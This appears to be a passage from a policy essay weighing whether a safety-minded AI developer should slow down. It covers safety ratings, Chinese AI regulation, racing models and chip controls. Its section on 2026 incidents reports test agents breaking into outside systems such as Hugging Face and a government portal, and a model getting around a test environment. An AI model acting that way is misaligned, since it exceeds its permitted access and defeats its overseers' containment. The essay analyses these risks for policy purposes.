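DeepSeek's releases are evidence about two terms in the break-even condition, *q*₀ (the rival's chance of winning without a slowdown) and *b* (the danger if it wins). Both were probably higher than many Americans had assumed. Amodei was less surprised, because Anthropic had thought for over a year that DeepSeek was probably China's best developer. But the releases can't show how much a slowdown would raise the rival's chance, because no leader had slowed down.

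R1 suggests that a developer that publishes a breakthrough and then pauses may not keep its lead for long, since a competitor could reproduce a new kind of model within four months of seeing it, even with the reasoning hidden. A developer that kept the breakthrough private would probably have longer, but DeepSeek already had its algorithm before o1 appeared, so it might have reached R1 without seeing o1. How long that would have taken is unknown.

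V4 is a weak test of an actual slowdown. DeepSeek released it while Anthropic was withholding Mythos from general sale, and V4 still trailed the best models American companies had released by about eight months, close to the gap Amodei had estimated for V3. DeepSeek had not used Anthropic's restraint to catch up, but OpenAI and Google kept releasing new models during that time, so frontier AI development in the US had hardly slowed overall.

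The safety results are stronger evidence, though they don't measure *b*. R1-0528 complied with about 12 times as many malicious requests as the American models, but that doesn't make a DeepSeek victory 12 times as likely to end in catastrophe. Weak refusals do harm only if the model knows something dangerous, and refusals don't protect against a model that escapes control. The tests also don't address Amodei's main worry, which was what an authoritarian government would do with the technology. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's staff seemed to be talented engineers and that he hoped they would copy Anthropic's safety methods.

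After R1, Amodei was still open to American developers slowing down. He wanted export controls to give the United States a two-year lead, the largest he thought feasible, and proposed spending perhaps six months of it on making American systems safe. The American lead in 2026 was much smaller, and a complete six-month halt could have used up most of it.

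## Whether rival developers are less careful

DeepSeek's weak refusals show how one company handled one kind of safeguard. A careful developer also has to find out what its models can do, protect them from thieves and admit when something goes wrong. Outsiders can look for evidence of care in five places:

- A published safety policy sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The company can change the policy whenever it likes.
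- Test results published before release show what the company knew about a model when it went on sale.
- Strong security keeps thieves from copying a model's weights, but companies rarely disclose how strong theirs is.
- Incident reports reveal failures, although a company that monitors its models closely will have more failures to report.
- Outside tests don't depend on the company's word. They mostly measure how a model responds to harmful requests.

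None of these indicators measures *b*, the chance that a rival causes a catastrophe if it develops advanced AI first. They show at most whether the rival takes precautions that should lower that chance.

### The AI Safety Index

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0. The table gives the overall scores and the grades in the three areas most relevant to catastrophic risk. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Z.ai is Zhipu's current name.

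| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety policy | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

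The best American company scored 2 points more than the worst American one, about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Elon Musk's xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, mainly because it failed on current harms, where reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors. But every American company, including xAI, scored higher than every Chinese one on risk assessment and safety policy. Meta, xAI and all three Chinese companies failed on existential safety.

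The companies differ most clearly in how they test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all described how they tested their flagship models for abilities useful in hacking and in biological or chemical attacks. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the company's early-warning threshold for hacking, but not the critical level above it. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it added safeguards before release. xAI published some test scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model a risk level. The institute's staff found no assessment of biological or hacking risks for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai published GLM-5's score on a test of finding software flaws, but presented it as a measure of ability rather than risk.

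Even the leading companies did poorly by the reviewers' standards. None had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help a person do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and the reviewers could not tell who at Google could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

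### Weaknesses of the ratings

The Index relies mostly on what companies publish, so a careless company is hard to tell from a secretive one. The institute assumes official reports are truthful, and it could not grade the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it. This gap is serious because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one study found that companies had kept their voluntary promises on weight security least well of all.

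The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call for one. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's survey. David Krueger, who campaigns for a pause, was one of the seven reviewers. Mistral told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its models' weights, as do the three Chinese companies.

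Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reached a similar ranking at the top in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. The agreement is limited confirmation, because most of the team work at SaferAI, the non-profit whose indicators the institute uses to assess safety policies.

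Policies can also get weaker. The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger levels. Several now make their precautions depend partly on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that governments have no durable alternative ready. A company that earned a good grade in June may therefore take fewer precautions in December, possibly because a rival was careless.

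### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies' poor grades partly reflect how little they publish. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch day. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered all three of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

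SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, so its figures don't support a direct comparison. It also counted each size and version of a model separately and did not apply the main model's results to the others, as Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains. The firm warned against using its figures to rank companies by safety or to conclude that a company had not tested its models privately.

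Some testing happens out of public view. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated nine medium risk and four lower. But most of the results CAICT publishes are anonymous, so outsiders can't use them to compare companies.

### What Chinese law requires before release

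Chinese law requires more of developers before release than American law does, but few of its requirements address catastrophic risks. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its model with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The technical standard for the assessment is officially voluntary, but regulators judge companies by it. The rules also cover training data, content labels and the requests a model must refuse.

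The penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, suspension of the service and, for crimes, prison. Regulators enforce the rules. In 2025 the internet regulator ran a national campaign against unfiled models, and by June of that year platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

These rules mostly govern what a product does to its users. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addressed frontier risks. The Interim Measures also exempt a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can use a powerful model internally without filing it. California's law focuses instead on catastrophic risks. A large developer there must publish a summary of its assessment of those risks when it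 releases a frontier model, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to release it. In June 2026 the federal government began building a process to test models' hacking abilities, but participation is voluntary, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

China also requires most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial regulator within four hours, according to Mondaq. Separate guidance asks generative AI providers to immediately report major incidents, such as large data leaks and serious violations of "core socialist values". These reports go to officials, so they don't help outsiders judge a company.

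Chinese regulators have recently paid more attention to loss of control over AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a government-backed safety framework that covers the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The latest version, from September 2026, warns of models that deceive evaluators or take system permissions without authorisation. The framework is not binding, but officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, and in May 2026 regulators told agent developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). Rules issued in April require companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

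Export rules that China proposed on 16 October 2026 could affect open weights most. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at attacking computer systems, escaping from test environments or copying itself, and would require licences for other frontier models. Companies already have to register such exports, although ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is less clear what counts as exporting a model. If the government adopts the ban and treats publishing weights as an export, Chinese companies could still build their most dangerous models but could no longer publish the weights.

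### Chinese frameworks for frontier risks

In China, research institutes have done more than companies to define catastrophic risks and test for them. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing and Singapore, published a framework that uses red lines to mark unacceptable dangers and yellow lines to warn that a model is approaching them. Under the original proposal, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a model below the yellow line needs only basic tests, while one above it needs much stronger assurance. The proposal was meant to extend safety policies such as Anthropic's.

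The laboratory then applied the framework to a range of frontier models and reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that none had crossed a red line in any of seven areas. None had crossed a yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. These were 2025 models, and the laboratory acknowledged that limits in its methods might affect the results.

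Companies have followed more slowly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) concludes that Chinese developers acknowledged tests for dangerous abilities but had not adopted them systematically. Seventeen companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, according to China Daily, and 13 signed commitments on AI agents in February 2026. One of the Index's reviewers described the commitments of companies without full policies as "generic and used only as a reference".

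Among Chinese developers, Z.ai has moved furthest toward managing AI risks. It was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and three of its employees helped write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The Index had criticised Z.ai for not having a framework. Contributing to one does not bind the company to follow it, but it suggests that some Chinese developers take these risks more seriously than their June grades implied.

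China has no public body equivalent to CAISI. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Overall, the evidence supports the premise that Chinese developers take fewer visible precautions against catastrophe than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it doesn't show how much more dangerous that makes them.

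### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, the four companies at the top of the Index, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, each reported that models under test had reached outside systems without permission. In the most serious known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia also said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. The evidence for the Index ended on 3 June, so the Hugging Face break-in could not affect OpenAI's grade.

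These incidents count against the idea that the leading companies have their models under control. Keeping a model inside its test environment is a basic precaution, and having a good safety policy did not guarantee it. But the incidents don't show that these companies are less careful than others. Developers find such failures by testing capable agents and monitoring them closely, so a company that did neither would have few to report.

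Chinese models can behave in similar ways. The Standard reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Outside testers discovered this, so it is little evidence of how carefully Moonshot tests its own models. Weak refusals may not always be a fault. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

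Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks the case for slowing down is the same whether these break-ins came from uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence, but the cause does matter for comparing developers. If the cause was negligence, a more careful company could have avoided them. If nobody yet knows how to control such agents, they would be dangerous whoever developed them, and the careful developer's advantage over its rivals would be smaller than it thinks.

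Either way, the incidents are a reason to raise the estimate of *a*, the careful developer's own risk at full speed. In the earlier worked example, that risk was 10 per cent, or 6 after a slowdown, and slowing down raised the total risk only if the rival's was above 22. If the careful developer's risk is really 20 per cent, and a slowdown still cuts it by two-fifths, to 12, then slowing down raises the total risk only if the rival's is above 44. A careful developer that finds it has been overconfident therefore has more reason to slow down, unless its rivals also turn out to be much more dangerous.

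### Each developer judges its own caution

Companies set their own danger thresholds and mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, partly because Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees the safety policy, judged that the model could not replace the company's senior researchers. That judgment may have been correct, but the officer worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

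A developer also has an interest in believing that it is safer than its competitors, because that belief justifies racing them. Anthropic scored far above xAI and DeepSeek in the outside ratings, but less than half a point above OpenAI and about two-thirds of a point above Google. OpenAI and Google are the companies best placed to overtake Anthropic if it slowed down, and the ratings suggest they are only slightly less careful, which weakens the company version of the third premise. The premise is stronger when the worry is that a slowdown by all three would help xAI or a Chinese company.

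If two companies each believe the other is careless, both may race harder. If their safety policies depend on competitors' behaviour, they may also relax their precautions, and each would become as careless as the other feared.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even honest and well-informed developers will estimate the same danger differently. If each can act alone, the most optimistic one is likely to act first. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It can arise whenever several people can each do something that affects everyone and make different errors in judging whether it is wise, even if none of them is greedy or reckless.

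Suppose releasing a system carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and any developer would release it if its own estimate of the risk was below 5 per cent. The developers' estimates follow a bell curve around the true figure, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A single developer would then release the system by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With five developers judging independently, at least one would do so about 58 per cent of the time. The lowest of the five estimates would average about 4 per cent.

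If the more worried developers stop, those that carry on will tend to be the ones that underestimate the danger, whatever their intentions. This somewhat supports the case for continuing, since a careful developer is right to expect that somebody will carry on and will probably be too optimistic.

But the developer deciding whether to continue is also one of the five. If it estimates the danger as lower than most of the others do, the most likely explanation is that it is too optimistic, and it should move its estimate towards theirs. This applies most strongly to a developer with a lead. Until a rival catches up, nobody else can take the next step, so the leader's restraint prevents the mistake and the curse is a reason to wait. Once a rival can take the same step, one developer's restraint no longer prevents the mistake, and the fear of leaving the decision to the most optimistic rival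 becomes a stronger argument. The usual case for continuing is that it protects a lead, so the curse weakens that case more than it supports it.

The effect is smaller than the example suggests if developers' estimates are not independent. Developers read much of the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably share some errors. If all their estimates were identical, there would be no curse, because either all of them would go ahead or none would. However, every developer gains from concluding that its product is safe, and averaging their estimates would not correct a bias they all share.

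## Whether joining the race raises the danger

How careful a rival is depends partly on how much competition it faces. A company that fears losing its place has less time to test its models, and a careful developer that speeds up to stay ahead adds to that fear. Critics of racing therefore say that the careful developer helps create the danger it cites as its reason for racing. In the break-even condition, racing would raise *b*, the chance that the rival causes a catastrophe if it wins. It would also raise *a*, because the careful developer would have less time to test its own models.

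### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known mathematical version of this reply. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's precautions therefore make it less likely to win, and they reduce the risk of disaster only if it wins.

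µ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, a team that abandons all its precautions gains as much as the difference between the least and most capable teams. If µ is 5, it gains only a fifth of that difference.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

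Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If every team chooses the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε then changes two things:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win, so the gain is ε*se*/µ.
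- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or total safety if µ is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity.

How much safety teams choose depends on what they know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, the weakest take the most risk, because a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its margin Δ over the second team. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. This is no longer worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*, so the leader's precautions can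 range from almost none when its rival is close to full when it is far ahead.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to five cases and gives the chance of disaster in per cent.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 37.5 | 63.0 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 58.3 | 71.2 | 68.8 |
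| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 52.4 | 34.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 4.3 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 21.5 |

Adding a third team usually makes a disaster more likely, much as Gan finds that laboratories race harder when there are more of them. The exception is the bottom two rows, where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against two competitors than against one.

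In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. Teams then have no special reason to take risks because they are behind, or to hurry because a rival is close. Public tests that rank companies' models could therefore add to the pressure to take risks. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that teams would need for any agreement. They are more confident about reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries, and about persuading teams to merge.

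### A team that keeps its precautions

All the teams in this model have the same values, and competition alone makes them careless. To represent a careful developer, one team has to choose total safety and convince the others that it will stick to that choice. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider this case, but their assumptions are enough to work it out.

In the first row of the table, neither of the two teams knows its own capability or the other's. If one commits to total safety, the other's best response is to raise its safety from 62.5 to about 89 per cent. Losing is now less bad for the second team, because the committed team's AI would not cause a disaster. The second team is also more likely to win, so it has more to lose by taking risks. The chance of disaster falls from 37.5 to about 7 per cent. The committed team wins only 39 per cent of the time instead of half, but it is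 better off by its own values because disaster is much rarer.

If one of three teams commits to taking every precaution, the chance of disaster falls from 58.3 per cent to about 37, almost exactly the risk when only two teams race. A developer that joins two others therefore adds about 21 percentage points of risk if it races as they do, and almost none if it takes every precaution. However, the careful team in this example wins only 7 per cent of the time, so it does little to keep the others from winning.

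These results depend on the rival believing the commitment. Once the rival has relaxed, the committed team could improve its own prospects by secretly taking fewer precautions. Real developers also cannot achieve total safety. In the model, every team knows exactly how its precautions affect the risk, but a real rival that doesn't believe in the danger won't weigh the chance of disaster against winning.

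### A race between paid volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in such a race. The main analysis covers 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the player one step forward and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the race, and the player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

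A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27. Both players were therefore better off if both were cautious, but a player who always chose Safe against someone who always chose Unsafe could expect only 5.4.

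Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. They were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and a separate test of their taste for gambling did not help to predict their choices. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted otherwise on both points.

The finding in the title comes from a later search for patterns in the data. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate pointed slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. "Falling behind drives unsafe development"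 is therefore a stronger claim than the data support.

The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high when the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't prove that one choice caused the other, because each player's choices reflected the whole race up to that point.

The strongest pattern is mildly encouraging for a developer thinking of slowing down, because a rival that sees restraint may show some in return. Each player saw the other's choice immediately, though, whereas an AI company can see a competitor's release dates but not how thoroughly it tests its models. The weaker pattern suggests that a developer that waits until it has fallen behind may be tempted to cut corners to catch up, so one that uses up its whole lead on a pause could lose some of the caution that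 made the pause worthwhile.

The experiment is a poor guide to how frightened people would behave, because a setback cost the winner a few pounds and harmed no one else. Every group also played against a rival under the same rules, so the results don't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to racing rather than to the extra points.

### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations describe a similar problem between states. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened, and the other's response leaves both less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race between the United States and China could create an intense security dilemma. Governments can count missiles but have no good measure of an AI system's power, so each would have to guess how strong the other was. If AI began to improve itself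 rapidly, one state could gain a decisive advantage before the other could respond.

A government that feared this might hand more military decisions to AI in order to react faster, or attack the rival's data centres before it was too late. The risk of an attack is harder to judge, because both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction would have no reason to start a war over it. A race affects safety more directly, because it leaves less time and money for safety research and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work on it together.

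Racing looks more attractive if it builds a lead that the winner can later use for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would give the United States room to slow down at the critical moment. *Triple Risk* replies that his plan depends on China not attacking before the United States reaches superintelligence, and that an American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. It adds that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the aims its makers intended. This last objection matters most here, because a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it is willing to use it for that purpose.

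Whether joining the race raises the danger depends largely on why the rival is racing. If China fears American dominance, American restraint could calm it. If its leaders want dominance whatever the United States does, restraint would only give them time. *Triple Risk* casts doubt on whether China is racing to superintelligence at all, citing the lack of both the secrecy of the nuclear arms race and public behaviour that suggests a sprint. It also argues that American talk of a race could provoke one. Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a secret programme would look much the same from outside. Still, if Beijing is not yet racing, the United States has more to lose by acting as if it were.

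### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies' changes to their own safety policies show that they take rivals into account. In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise in the third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

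Anthropic justified weakening its promise with almost exactly the argument against a unilateral slowdown. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, it wrote, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore acted on what it expected its rivals to do, before any pause had put it at a disadvantage. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

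Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that can speed up research dramatically, for example by fitting two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and reports that outsiders review. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced. It will try to meet the standard it recommends for the industry in full when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

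A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of Anthropic's policy change, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Anthropic's own list shows four further versions of the policy by July 2026.

OpenAI's 2025 clause is narrower. The company may lower the safeguards it requires in one area of danger, such as hacking, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can get the same help from another.

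That reasoning is sound for misuse but not for loss of control. If a rival's model might escape its developer's control, a second such model adds to the danger, however careless the rival was. The clause would do the most harm if OpenAI applied it to loss-of-control risks.

The two policies also start from different defaults. OpenAI keeps its stricter safeguards until a rival has acted badly, like a player who begins with Safe and then copies the opponent. Anthropic holds back its fullest commitments until rivals have shown that they will act well. If developers can't verify each other's precautions, the industry standard goes unmet under Anthropic's approach, even when every developer would prefer to meet it. Anthropic's protections are still substantial, so its default is far from the Unsafe choice in the experiment.

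Neither text shows how a company will behave. Anthropic delayed pretraining for at least six weeks in November 2026, nine months after it gave up its promise to pause. But a rival can rely much less on a delay that a company can announce and end whenever it likes than on a commitment. In the calculation with one committed team, the rival becomes more careful because it knows in advance that its competitor will keep its precautions.

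### The race to the top

Amodei defends staying at the frontier with what Anthropic calls the race to the top. As Mowshowitz explains, a leading company shows by example that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to make others adopt them. For instance, competition for recruits can push rivals to copy a practice that candidates like. The term doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

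There is some evidence that one developer's safety commitments lead its rivals to make similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies within eight months of Anthropic's first one, although governments were also pressing for such policies. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Mowshowitz called both commitments excellent, and attributes the companies' failure to honour them in full partly to their wish to protect trade secrets.

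Developers can also spread bad practice by example. Anthropic cited its competitors when it gave up its promise to pause, and other developers could then cite Anthropic.

A simulation offers theoretical support for the idea that a few companies can influence the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) extended Han and colleagues' simulation, in which developers tend to copy whoever earns more, to networks of up to about 1,000 developers. When a few developers had many more competitors than the rest, unsafe development became much rarer under almost all conditions. The researchers suggest that regulators could change the behaviour of the whole population by concentrating on a minority of developers. But the network did little to reduce unsafe behaviour when every developer competed with all the others, or when each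 had the same small number of competitors. The handful of frontier companies look more like this case, because nearly all of them compete with each other.

Careful people at the frontier can also do good by studying the strongest models and asking governments for rules, since officials can't easily dismiss them as outsiders who don't understand the technology. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls for laws that require risk assessments and testing, and says self-regulation by large technology companies shouldn't be treated as a complete solution. A careful leader might also be the first to see a serious danger, and stop. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would recognise that point and act on it. Since February, outsiders have also had less in the company's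 written policy to hold it to.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, and other companies follow it in both races. He considers even the "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks better safety practices do little to make up for a faster race. Anthropic has helped some competitors go faster, since Chinese companies have trained their models on Claude's answers.

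Nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The effect probably depends on how many others would be racing anyway. With µ at 1, enmity at 0.8 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 37.5 to 58.3 per cent, but adding a sixth raises it only from 75 to about 79. On those assumptions, a company does much more harm by helping to start a race than by joining a crowded field, and leaving a crowded field does little to reduce the danger.

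A team can also stop adding to the danger without leaving the race. In the three-team example, a team lowers the chance of disaster by about 21 percentage points whether it withdraws or stays and takes every precaution. If it stays, it can continue its safety research and keep some influence over the others' practices, which supports the critics' view that a company can set an example without leading. But it has to accept that it will almost certainly not build the technology first.

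## Chip controls and model security as protection for a lead

The careful team in that example had almost no chance of winning because it could do nothing to slow its rivals. But a country can restrict what its rivals buy, rent or copy, and Amodei's plan for pacing AI depends on this. The Indian Express reported his view that American companies should not slow down alone if Chinese companies are free to keep advancing. He therefore wants limits on chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power, along with stronger protection against distillation and model theft.

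Chip controls and model security can make a lead last longer. In the earlier calculation, cutting China's pace by a quarter doubled how long the United States could stay ahead while moving at half speed. But controls only provide extra time, and they don't make American models safer unless somebody uses that time for safety work.

### Chips and the machines that make them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A seller needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the government still bars sales of Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Rubin. Other controls cover the machines used to make such chips.

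A ban on chip sales works gradually, because companies keep the chips they already own. But if the leaders' compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, then after a year a company that can't add chips will have only a quarter of the compute it needs to keep its relative position. Limits on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect, because they determine how many chips China can make in later years. Anthropic argues that Chinese factories won't be able to make enough good chips without the most advanced lithography machines, and that tighter limits on older machines and their maintenance would hold them back further.

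Chinese companies' complaints are some of the best evidence that the chip controls work. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that China "meaningfully lags only on compute".

Smugglers get some chips past the controls. According to Anthropic's paper, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If the charges are true, those servers were worth about as much as the hardware Nvidia legally sold to China in its best recent quarter. Researchers have also found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI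 chips to China as pressure mounts*. Such patterns can indicate the type of chip but not its location, so they can't show whether a company smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips but can still train large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse license applications for these exports, and it now judges each one separately.

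Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on H200 sales to China. Sales must not reduce supply to American customers, and shipments to China can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. Chinese buyers have to screen their own customers, and an independent tester in the United States must check the chips. The US government also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the United States.

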